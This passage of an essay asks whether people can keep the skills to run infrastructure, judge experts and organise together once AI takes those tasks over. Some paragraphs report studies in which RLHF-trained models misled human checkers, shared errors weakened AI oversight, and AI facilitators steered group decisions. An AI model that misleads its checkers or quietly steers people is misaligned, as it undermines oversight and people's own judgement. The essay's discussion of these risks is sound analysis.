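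The findings also matter to voters, because the blackout started an argument about energy policy. According to The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026), it raised doubts about Spain's reliance on renewables and its plan to close its nuclear plants, though the government and some experts denied that these had exposed the grid to a blackout. The panel's explanation doesn't fully support either side. Solar and wind plants did fail to help control the voltage, but partly because of how they were set up, and Red Eléctrica has recommended a voltage-control service covering every kind of generator. A legislator who blamed the blackout on renewables as such might vote to keep a nuclear plant open when a cheaper rule change would have worked, while one who thought renewables had nothing to do with it might never change the rules.

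Legislators need to know that grids have limits no law can change, though they don't need to be able to calculate a voltage. They could learn this from a good briefing, which an AI could give. ENTSO-E (2026) said that markets, regulations and energy policies must stay aligned with the physical limits of the system. Even with a perfect operator, the public would still have to decide how much to spend on staying well inside those limits, because that is a choice about aims.

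People who understand a system can also do little without information about it. The Spanish government's inquiry relied on data that companies gave voluntarily, and then asked the 67 companies and other bodies it had consulted for permission to publish. One agreed, six insisted on confidentiality, three wanted to approve the text first, and 57 gave no express permission. A year after the blackout, at a hearing recorded by Spain's lower house (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026), the head of the power company Iberdrola España was still being asked whether the full control-room transcripts should be public so that citizens and experts could analyse them. Spain had plenty of people who could have understood the data, so training more of them would not have solved the lack of access.

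### Sextants and autopilots

Appiah describes how the US Naval Academy neglected celestial navigation, or finding a ship's position from the stars, for years after satellite positioning arrived. It restored a basic course after it began to worry that an enemy might jam the satellite signals. Most of its graduates will never use a sextant at sea, but a fleet may need only a few people who know how.

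A sextant is a good backup for satellite navigation because the two share almost nothing, so a sextant still works when the satellite signal is jammed. A backup control room that uses the same software and power supply as the main one could fail along with it. A basic course doesn't make anyone proficient with a sextant, though, so the navy's reserve of skilled navigators depends on whether some of those students keep practising after they graduate.

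Airlines need far more of their people to keep the reserve skill. In 1997, Warren Vanderburgh, an American Airlines captain, gave the airline's pilots a talk called "Children of the Magenta Line", after the coloured line that shows the planned course on a cockpit display. Schooling (2026) recounts in *Who's Flying the Plane?* that Vanderburgh's team had blamed 68 per cent of the problems it reviewed on pilots mismanaging the automation. Vanderburgh wanted pilots to keep using automation, but he described three ways to fly (by hand, with the autopilot, or with the full flight computer) and thought a professional should know when to step down to a simpler one. He said the airlines' own culture had pushed pilots to use the most automation at all times.

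The US Federal Aviation Administration requires airline pilots to maintain their manual flying skills by practising in a simulator, including at low speed and with unreliable airspeed readings. Since 2013 it has also urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions are suitable.

The number of people who must hold a reserve skill depends largely on how quickly one of them can get to a failure. A fleet can manage with a few navigators because a ship can usually wait for a position or get one from another ship. An airliner's own crew has to be able to fly it if the autopilot cuts out, because there is no time to wait for a specialist. A power grid needs both arrangements. Each region needs crews who can reach its substations within hours, but a handful of experts for the whole country could advise on unusual faults by telephone, as long as the telephone network is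 still working.

### Attackers with AI

People can still use AI to attack infrastructure that a benevolent AI runs. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public warning of 5 December, reports AI-enabled campaigns against organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains that the FBI uses "super intelligence" for what most people call "artificial intelligence" because an executive order requires it. The term therefore doesn't indicate how capable the attackers' software is.

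The warning covers break-ins and stolen data, but no attacks that cut off power or water. This is only partly reassuring, because the attackers in Ukraine also spent months stealing passwords and studying the networks before they cut the power.

The FBI says these attacks move much faster than human ones, so it advises organisations to let software cancel stolen credentials and isolate affected systems automatically, with staff reviewing the results afterwards. This is sensible for the same reason that automatic reactors would have been in Spain. But software that isolates a control system may also cut off the operators who use it, and somebody then has to run the plant by hand. Faster automatic defences could make hand operation rarer without removing the need for it.

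### A reserve of 200 operators

A country that wants to retain operators who can run its grid by hand must keep hiring them while AI does their work. As a hypothetical example, suppose it has 200 such operators, each of whom trains for four years and then works for 25. If their ages are evenly spread, 8 retire each year, so the country must recruit 8 a year and will have 32 in training at any time.

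Now suppose the AI works so well that the country stops recruiting for ten years, and then changes its mind.

| Years since the freeze began | Qualified operators | In training | What is happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 32 | Recruitment stops |
| 4 | 200 | 0 | The last trainees have qualified |
| 10 | 152 | 0 | Recruitment starts again |
| 14 | 120 | 32 | The first new recruits qualify |
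| 29 | 120 | 32 | The missing recruits would have begun to retire |
| 39 | 200 | 32 | The reserve is back to full strength |

For the first four years after hiring stops, the number of operators doesn't fall, because people who were already in training replace those who retire. Over the next six years, 48 operators retire and nobody replaces them, which leaves 152. When hiring resumes, another 32 retire before the first recruits qualify, which leaves 120. After that, 8 qualify and 8 retire each year. The number begins to grow only when the missing recruits would have reached retirement, and it recovers fully 29 years after hiring resumes.

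Suppose also that restarting the grid takes 150 operators. The country would still have 152 on the day the freeze ended, so an official could truthfully report that ten years without hiring had caused no shortage. Three months later the reserve would fall to 150, and it would then stay below that level for more than 22 years.

The country could catch up faster by recruiting 16 people a year. It would have 200 operators again by year 24, ten years after the first of these recruits qualified. But in year 14 it would have 64 trainees and only 120 operators to teach them, or about one trainee for every two operators, compared with one for every six before the freeze. A government applying the recoverability rule would have to count these years as part of the time it takes to relearn the skill.

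### What a head-count misses

Even if recruitment continues as normal after the AI takes over in year 0, the number of operators can be misleading. The country will still have 200 qualified operators in year 25, but none of them will ever have run the grid day to day, because everyone who did will have retired. Bainbridge's worry about later operators would apply to all of them.

How much this matters depends on how much of the job people can write down. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi studied an extreme case, nuclear weapons design, in a 1995 paper. The basic physics was widely known, but the American designers they interviewed relied heavily on judgement, which newcomers developed over years of working with experienced colleagues and seeing how their designs performed in tests. Countries that built a bomb later often found it harder than they had expected. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded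 that if designers stopped work for long enough, nuclear weapons could in a sense be uninvented, even if the documents survived. People could build them again, but it would be more like inventing them than following written instructions.

Running a grid is probably easier to relearn than designing a bomb. Grids operate every day and produce a lot of data, and operators can practise on simulators, while weapons designers depended on rare and secret explosions. But some of the knowledge needed to run a grid may never have been recorded in the data. Appiah mentions the pulp mills that the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff visited in the 1980s as they switched to computers. Workers who used to judge the pulp by how slick or sticky it felt now watched numbers in another room. The new system was faster and safer, but if it had failed after those workers retired, their successors would have had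 the readings without knowing how good pulp should feel.

How recently each operator has run a real system matters more than how many operators there are. Suppose each of the 200 works five shifts a year without the AI, in a region that needs four operators on each of three daily shifts. They would work 1,000 shifts, enough to run that region by hand for about 83 days a year. Customers there might pay slightly more for electricity on those days, or have a few more faults. The AI could monitor the operators and intervene before a mistake caused a blackout, which would make practice much safer than it was when Bainbridge recommended it. But operators who always expect the AI to rescue them may never learn to cope without it, so on some of those days they would have to work without that protection.

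## Judging experts and AI claims

Few of the legislators who had to respond to the Iberian blackout could have checked a voltage calculation, so they had to decide whether to believe the engineers who could. Some of those engineers worked for a grid company with an interest in blaming the generators. Socrates raises the same problem in Plato's *Charmides* when he wonders whether someone who isn't a doctor could tell a real doctor from an impostor. Until now, a layperson who doubted one doctor could ask another who knew as much. If AI comes to know far more than any human specialist, the specialists who used to do the checking will be laypeople too.

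### Evidence a layperson can use

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree when she knows too little to settle the question and has no time to learn. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what qualified judges think of them (including those who award credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

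Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic than Goldman about how well people can use such evidence. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argues that anyone with an ordinary education and web access can easily judge which scientists to trust, at least on climate change. She says people should check whether a scientist has the right expertise, is honest and answers criticism, and whether trustworthy experts agree. She ranks expertise from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, up to the leaders of the field in question. Anderson thinks democracy depends on this ability because citizens can't assess the science behind many policies themselves, but those policies can still be legitimate if citizens can reliably tell whom to believe.

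Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replies that people need expertise to apply these criteria well. Climate sceptics can also point to scientists with excellent credentials, and accuse the mainstream of groupthink and chasing grants. Scientists do rely on one another constantly, and only someone who knows the field can judge whether they do so too much. Levy thinks people mostly use the criteria to extend their existing trust to new sources, so the criteria help those who started with good sources and mislead those who didn't.

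He is probably right about disputes that drag on for years, since people have already settled the easy ones. But the criteria still work on many other questions. A citizen who starts with a good newspaper and a competent doctor can reach sensible views about a lot that she can't check. For that, other people have to know enough to keep the newspaper and the doctor trustworthy.

### When the expert is an AI

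Goldman thinks a novice who can't follow an argument can still notice who argues better. In Anderson's example, someone who rejects evolution says there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading from four-legged animals to modern whales, and the first speaker repeats the claim. A listener can see that this is a bad answer without knowing any biology. But Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies may show only polish, and AI can give a polished reply on any subject, whether or not it is right. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite studies in which people took a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, adds that AI systems lack the hesitation and self-doubt that can warn us about a human expert. Developers can train a model to state how confident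 it is, but users then have to find out whether those statements are reliable.

Evidence about an expert's interests is also harder to use when the expert is an AI. Goldman describes a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI has no career or shares to protect, which Lange counts in its favour, but its developer has commercial interests. A layperson can easily look up who made a model, but not whether those interests affected its answer. A benevolent AI would have no such bias, but people would need a way to know that it was benevolent.

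Credentials are useful partly because human abilities tend to come together. Someone who has qualified as a doctor can almost certainly read a dosage table. But *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* argues that people have authority on a narrower range of questions than their expertise suggests, so it isn't enough to know who the experts are. This is a bigger problem with AI, which can do very well on one task and badly on another that looks similar. Tsipursky describes a trial with 758 consultants in which those using AI worked faster and gave better answers on 18 tasks within its abilities. On one problem chosen to be beyond the AI, the consultants using it were 19 per cent less likely to be right than those without it. The model is now too old for the trial to be much evidence about current systems, and the trial didn't show that anyone had lost a skill. But the consultants were doing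 their own kind of work, and many of them still didn't notice when the AI did it badly.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Hardly anyone can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that the rest of us don't. This kind of evidence may work even better for AI, because researchers can test a model on thousands of questions with known answers, more than any human expert would agree to answer. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, suggest that AI may be both a scientific instrument and an expert. People trust an instrument such as a thermometer because its readings have matched other measurements, and they don't expect it to explain them.

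But a track record can cover only questions whose answers people eventually learn. Levy mentions research attributing more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in richer countries to the 2008 recession, and other research finding that overall death rates tend to fall in recessions. If experts still can't agree on what happened, a novice can't use the result to decide which forecaster was right. Forecasts about taxes and benefits often have this problem. And no track record could show that the ministry's income rule strikes the right balance, because that depends on what people want the benefit to do.

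### When several models agree

Someone who doubts an AI could ask several other AIs. Whether their agreement is evidence depends on how independent they are of each other. Goldman shows this with simple probability.

Suppose an expert would endorse a claim 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 20 per cent if it were false. His endorsement is four times as likely if the claim is true, so a novice who began with even odds should now think the claim 80 per cent likely. If a second expert is equally reliable and independent, her agreement multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent. But if she repeats whatever the first expert says, she would have agreed whether or not the claim was true, and the novice should stay at 80 per cent. Goldman points out that her agreement adds nothing even if she doesn't repeat everything, as long as she is just as likely to repeat the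 first expert's mistakes as his correct opinions.

Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. The objection has some merit for human followers, because a person who compared ten teachers before choosing one has given us some evidence about the one they chose. But copies of the same AI model haven't chosen whom to follow, so Goldman's principle does seem to apply to them.

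Most sources are neither independent nor identical. If *n* sources make errors with an average pairwise correlation of *ρ*, averaging them is as precise as averaging this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Five models with a correlation of 0.8 are therefore worth 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2 independent models. Consulting more models barely helps, since the equivalent number of independent models can never exceed 1/*ρ*. A hundred such models would be worth just under 1.25.

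A correlation of 0.8 is high but plausible. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.83 between small models estimating rough quantities, though measures less affected by extreme cases gave 0.60 to 0.69. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models classifying software had a correlation of about 0.52, which makes them worth about 1.6 independent models.

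The best models don't do much better. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies, were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56. Together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) had already found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

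*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, although fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time. On three sets of questions, the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes. Kohli's figures for human annotators are 4.0 to 5.8, so people also share mistakes, but less than the models do.

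The models are still worth consulting despite these numbers. A judge that is right 92 per cent of the time is very useful, and the formula measures how much independent information there is, not how often the majority is right. But someone who asks a second leading model to check the first learns less from its agreement than she may think.

Hossain and colleagues also found that adding five weaker models to six leading ones raised the group's equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The weaker models made different mistakes from the leading ones. This suggests a reason to keep human judges even after AI surpasses them, since a less accurate judge can still flag problems that others miss. But a human judge probably shouldn't have an equal vote, because the mixed group's majority was right slightly less often than the majority of the three leading models.

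Human judges are useful in this way only if they reach their own views. If analysts, journalists and voters all start from the same model's answer, they resemble the blind followers in Goldman's example. Rost similarly argues that institutional checks that work separately when officials know only somewhat more than the public can fail together when the gap is very large, because they all depend on the same ability to oversee. A court, a regulator and a newspaper that all ask the same AI whether a decision was sound provide little more than one check.

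### Checking a result and understanding it

In mathematics, people can check an AI's work without trusting the AI. In early November 2026, a system run by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, certified the result. To rely on that certificate, people have to trust Lean and check that the formal statement matches the conjecture, but they don't have to follow the proof. According to Scott Aaronson's blog post *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026), human experts have also worked through the proof and understood it.

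By understanding a proof, mathematicians can still learn why a theorem holds and where else the method might work. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, think AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), they require a video of an author explaining each submission. But the public wouldn't need the explanation if it only wanted to know whether a conjecture was true.

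A public that has to act on a result needs to know more than that its proof is correct. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which is meant to protect data even from quantum computers. An internal model had found the results, and the proof checker Lean had verified the proofs. One paper described a new attack, a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems. A proof checker can verify a theorem like that, but it can't determine whether a bank should change its encryption.

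The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, addressed that question in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The panel found that the attack doesn't break the new US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. On 3 December, the US standards agency NIST said it had also assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

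To reach these conclusions, the assessors needed to know how the problems in the theorem differ from the ones that protect real data. They also needed a sense of how attacks develop, because nobody has proved that this one will improve, and they had to weigh the risk of adopting the new standards against that of keeping the old ones. A minister or a bank's directors could check whether the assessors were independent, but couldn't have done the assessment themselves.

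Only other cryptographers could replace the panel, or perhaps a different AI, if its errors were independent enough. A small country might borrow another country's experts. But cryptographers learn to judge attacks largely by looking for them, and AI is now starting to do that work. If universities and agencies stop training people to find attacks, the supply of assessors will shrink as the reserve of grid operators did, and recover about as slowly.

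Outsiders had much less to go on a few days later, when Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced on 5 December that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms or publish their methods, which was sensible, since attackers could have used them, but it left the public with no argument or proof to check.

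People could still use some of Goldman's other evidence. The two companies are rivals, and both brought forward their own switch to newer standards, which suggests that they believed what they were saying. Britain's cybersecurity agency also confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and saw no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The US government had briefed the agency, so its agreement adds more if its own cryptographers worked through the mathematics than if they relied on what the Americans told them. An agency without cryptographers would have had to rely on the Americans.

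### Must a good judge be able to do the work?

People often judge work they couldn't do themselves. A diner can tell that a meal is bad without being able to cook. Levy accepts in a footnote that choosing between two answers arguably takes less expertise than finding one. A judge can start from what both sides agree on. Machine-checked proofs are an extreme example, because almost nobody who relies on one could have written it.

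In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the engineers who used AI fell furthest behind on debugging, the skill they needed to check the AI's code. Mitchell and colleagues likewise think overseers need to know the work well to step in when a system goes wrong.

How much skill a person needs to judge a piece of work depends largely on whether it can be tested without that skill. Proofs can be, and so can car repairs, since anyone can see whether the car starts. An explanation of the ministry's income rule can't. An official can see that the explanation is clear and consistent without knowing anything beyond what it contains. But to notice that it leaves out people whose earnings vary from week to week, she probably needs to have dealt with some of them. Someone judging this kind of work doesn't have to be as good at it as the AI or do it every day, but she does need some experience of doing it.

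There is some evidence that human reviewers can keep up with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed did double, and the share that the firm later reversed didn't rise. But a firm reverses a change only after somebody notices a problem, so the share might not have risen even if reviewers had become worse at noticing problems.

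Mitchell and colleagues expect reviewing to make people worse at noticing problems, or, in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's argument about plant operators to people who supervise AI agents, whose plans and actions arrive faster than anyone can read them. A supervisor who has approved hundreds of routine requests stops paying close attention to them. Developers may then use her approvals to train the system. If she tends to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, the system will learn to produce more of them, and these will be even harder to question.

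The argument is plausible, but it comes from a position paper that didn't measure overseers' skills over time. Much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation, short experiments and people's accounts of their own work. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that someone using a search engine only has to evaluate a document, while someone supervising an agent has to keep track of a plan that is under way. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to keep track of such a plan.

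Most of their remedies are inexpensive. Overseers could write down their own view before seeing the AI's, regularly do some of the work without the AI, and take breaks. Employers could plant known errors to see whether overseers catch them, and stop rewarding quick approvals.

Mitchell and colleagues also reject the idea that well-designed AI will make oversight unnecessary, partly because nobody has shown that AI will become that reliable. This is a good reason to keep overseeing today's systems, but people with a benevolent AI could safely stop checking most factual claims.

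### Can AI help people judge AI?

People who can't judge an AI's answer can perhaps get help from another AI, but they then have to decide whether to believe the second AI.

Two experiments from 2024 suggest that such help can work but can also mislead people. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two AI models argue for different answers to questions about a text that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without a debate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied a model trained to win human approval. The training made the model more convincing but not more accurate. When people had a few minutes to check its answers, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for questions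 about a text and 18 for programming problems. The models in both experiments are old, and newer ones are probably better at both helping and misleading people.

The judges in the debates could check some of what the models told them, because the models could quote from the hidden text and software marked which quotations were genuine. AI help isn't circular when it leads people to something they can check in another way, such as a quotation, a document or a sum. An AI could show a claimant the parliamentary debate in which ministers explained the income rule, and she could read it herself. If it can offer only another model's opinion, she still has to take an AI's word for it, and the two models may share mistakes.

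She could also decide in advance when to defer. One view that Lange considers is that people should let a reliable AI's verdict replace their own reasons, because mixing in their own weaker judgement would make them less accurate. He rejects this and argues that people should weigh the AI's verdict together with what they already know. In practice, his rule still tells them to defer most of the time. They should hold back if:

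- the question is outside the area in which the AI has proved reliable;
- there is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same mistake;
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees; or
- they have a reason that the AI probably hasn't considered.

The rule is sensible, and it offers an answer to Lafont's worry about blind deference. But someone has to notice when an exception applies. A patient may know that she stopped taking a drug last week and that the AI hasn't taken this into account. She is unlikely to know that the AI was never tested on people her age, so she needs doctors and regulators who know this.

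The exceptions would rarely arise on factual questions if the AI were as capable and well-meaning as the benevolent AI. We would then usually be right to let its verdict replace our own, and refusing might just be vanity. People would still have to decide what they wanted from a policy once they knew its effects. They would also need to notice when an answer that sounded factual depended on a choice about goals that they hadn't made. For example, an AI that says "the rule is working well" may mean only that the rule keeps spending down.

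*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* argues against giving AI a privileged place in passing information to citizens. It argues instead for a system in which the people who pass on expert knowledge can challenge one another. This system would be slower, and these people would make mistakes that AI wouldn't. But it would keep some people in practice at judging claims, and their mistakes would be less likely to match the AI's.

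### What the EU requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this law. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, people who oversee high-risk systems must be able to watch for anomalies, guard against relying on the systems too much and interpret their outputs. They must also be able to intervene, and to override, reverse or disregard those outputs. Organisations that use such systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

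These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July postponed the Act's duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

Xie and Cullen (2025) criticize current rules in *Beyond Procedural Compliance* for assuming that people can already oversee AI and for offering no way to develop that ability. This seems slightly unfair to the Act, which does mention training. But a course on how the software works won't keep an overseer in practice at deciding claims.

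Under the Act, software is high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who can get essential benefits. If the ministry were in the EU, it would therefore have to appoint someone with the power to disregard the software. That person could use the power well only if they could tell when a decision was wrong.

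## Agreeing and acting together without AI in between

An official who can tell that a benefit decision is wrong may be able to reverse it, but changing the rule behind it usually takes a group. Suppose the income rule is unfair to people whose earnings vary from week to week. Those claimants would have to find one another, agree on what to ask for and keep asking until a minister responded. AI could do much of this for them by summarising their views, drafting their demands, negotiating the wording and arranging who does what. This is AI mediation, in which AI acts as a go-between for people trying to agree or act together. The claimants might get a better rule sooner this way, but they might never learn to agree and organise without the AI.

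### What a go-between takes over

Acting together involves several steps, and AI can take over some of the work at each one.

| Step | What the claimants would do themselves | What an AI go-between could do |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a shared problem | Compare letters and find the same odd deduction | Settle each complaint privately, or tell them about one another |
| Putting it into words | Work out what exactly is unfair | Draft the complaint |
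| Hearing objections | Listen to claimants who would lose from a change | Summarise the objections in a milder tone |
| Bargaining | Decide what to give up | Propose a compromise that it predicts everyone will accept |
| Making promises | Say who will write to the newspapers and who will speak at the hearing | Assign the tasks |
| Holding one another to them | Ask the person who didn't turn up what happened | Give the task to someone else |

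People could stop noticing shared problems even if nobody set out to mediate between them. Claimants in a waiting room may discover that the same deduction has cost all of them money. If an AI helps each of them at home and makes up for any hardship, they never learn that others have the same problem, and the rule stays as it is. A good AI could tell them, but then whether a grievance became public would depend on the AI mentioning it.

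Rousse treats most of these steps as skills of care, which people keep only by practising. One is being struck by something that seems to matter before weighing whether it is worth the trouble. Another is putting a concern into words. The phrase "sexual harassment", for example, helped women recognise a common kind of mistreatment at work and organise against it. People also need the courage to commit to something that may fail, and the ability to make requests and promises, repair the damage when somebody lets the others down, and hold one another to account.

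Rousse fears that if AI drafts people's arguments for them, they will never turn vague unease into a real commitment. That seems too strong, because most of the women who used the phrase "sexual harassment" hadn't invented it. People often find out what they think by hearing someone else say it. An AI's draft could help people in the same way if they argued about it and changed it, but probably not if they signed it because it read well.

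*How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?*, a paper from DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, describes seven "deliberative muscles": self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation. Vulnerability includes sharing feelings and sitting through real conflict. The paper's test of a tool is what people can do after they stop using it. An abacus strengthens arithmetic because someone who learned on one can still do arithmetic without it. A tool competes with a skill if the skill is weaker after people stop using the tool. Hardly anyone has tested deliberation tools in this way, so most of the paper's verdicts on them are reasoned guesses.

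The two accounts disagree about scheduling. DemocracyNext counts it, along with transcription and translation, as work that AI can do with almost no loss of people's skills. Rousse includes it in the work through which people build trust. Both are partly right. Finding an evening when twelve people are free doesn't teach anyone much, but asking someone to give up her only free evening, and owing her a favour afterwards, is part of what keeps people working together on a campaign.

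### Organising without the organiser

People who can organise only through an AI system can organise against it only if it lets them. A benevolent AI presumably would let them, and would pass on calls for its own replacement as faithfully as any other message. But the people most likely to want it replaced are those who no longer trust it, and they would have to rely on it to find allies and put their case. If people lost the ability to act together without AI, even a helpful mediator could unintentionally capture their veto, in Clark's sense. And if taking part is itself a piece of self-government, losing that ability matters even if people never want to replace the AI.

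Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who toured the United States in 1831 and 1832, argued in *Democracy in America* that people learn to cooperate by cooperating. He described how Americans who found a road blocked would form a group to deal with it before they thought of calling the authorities. He regarded political associations as free schools in which citizens learned how to associate, and thought they then used the skill for everything else. He also predicted a vicious circle in which the more a government did what associations used to do, the more people would lose the idea of associating and the more they would need the government. By his reasoning, an AI that cleared every blocked road would have the same effect, even if it was meant to help.

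Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, found firmer evidence for this idea by studying communities that share fisheries, forests and irrigation canals. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she describes fishers at Alanya, in Turkey, who had fought over the best fishing spots. Through about a decade of trial and error, they worked out a way to share them. Each September they drew lots for starting spots, and every day each boat moved one spot along, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. They hardly needed officials to enforce this, because anyone who found another boat in their spot would object.

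An AI could have designed that rota in seconds, but the fishers might not have kept to it. Ostrom found that in most of the arrangements that lasted, the people who had to follow the rules could help change them. Her cases show that successful institutions can take years of practice to build. They don't show how quickly people lose the skill of cooperating, because she didn't measure how that skill changed.

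Ostrom's work in Nepal is a more direct warning about outside help. Farmers at the top of an irrigation canal get water first, but they needed the farmers at the bottom to help repair the simple dams that floods kept damaging. In a 1993 paper, she and Roy Gardner found that water was shared less equally where a canal had permanent concrete works. The engineers meant well, and the concrete was better than mud and branches. The farmers at the bottom may have been as good at bargaining as ever, but the farmers at the top no longer needed their labour and so had less reason to leave them any water.

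### The Habermas Machine

The best-known experiment supporting AI mediation was published in Science as *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). The Google DeepMind team built a system called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions.

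In groups of about five, people privately wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system counted these predictions as votes and returned the winning statements. The participants then ranked those statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the one they liked best, and the system used the criticisms to revise it. Each question took about 15 minutes.

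Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups of six. One member of each group was trained to mediate and promised a generous bonus for writing statements the others preferred. The others preferred the AI's statement 56 per cent of the time. They also endorsed the AI's statements more strongly, even after the analysis allowed for their greater length.

Groups also became less divided after mediation. The gap between the percentages of members who agreed and disagreed with a proposal grew by about eight points on average. In a group of five that splits four to one, for example, the gap is 60 points. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. The system's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29 per cent of the divided groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of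 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The results were similar in a virtual assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population.

These are good results, but the experiment didn't compare mediation with conversation. In the condition without a mediator, people read and rated one another's written opinions, and their views didn't converge, though they might have if people had talked. Views seemed to converge similarly when the human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from having any mediator who consults people privately. The human mediators also weren't professionals and had no chance to revise their statements after criticism.

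The participants also didn't have to make or keep promises, or do anything together once they had agreed. The Habermas Machine only helped them put a view into words, take account of objections and find a compromise. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, accept that people who never meet may not develop trust, empathy or a willingness to return favours. They add that a policy everyone supports in principle may fail if the people who have to make it work don't trust one another. A campaign by benefit claimants would depend heavily on such trust, while a consultation on the voting age might need little.

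### Newer trials

In more recent experiments, the AI joins a live conversation, so people at least talk to each other. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three choose the best of three job candidates. Each member knew some facts that the others didn't, and the group could identify the best candidate only by pooling them. In some groups, an AI summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and argued against early agreement, without knowing which candidate was best. Of the 46 groups without AI, 15 unanimously chose the right candidate. When the AI addressed the whole group, 26 of 46 did, and the result was the same when it messaged each member privately.

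*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) found less benefit. In two studies, 879 people in groups of three discussed how to divide real money between charities. AI facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, perhaps because most groups already agreed closely without them. Córdova and colleagues may have found a larger effect because their groups had something important to learn from one another.

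Participants in the charity study still preferred having a facilitator, often because they felt it included everyone, but participation was no more balanced. One AI model wrote nearly six times as many words as the three people in its group combined. The facilitators also changed where the money went. One reduced the share for a women's charity by 5.5 percentage points compared with groups that had no facilitator, apparently because facilitators kept repeating unusual proposals and made them seem more respectable. People with no practice at running their own discussions might find such influence even harder to notice.

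AI may also help people who are angry with each other. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), 47.3 per cent of disputes ended without a settlement when an AI mediated, compared with 54.3 per cent without a mediator and 58.0 per cent with a human one. Those gaps could be due to chance. The evidence that the AI calmed people down is better, since their negative emotions fell after its messages but not after a human mediator's.

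### People who were shut out before

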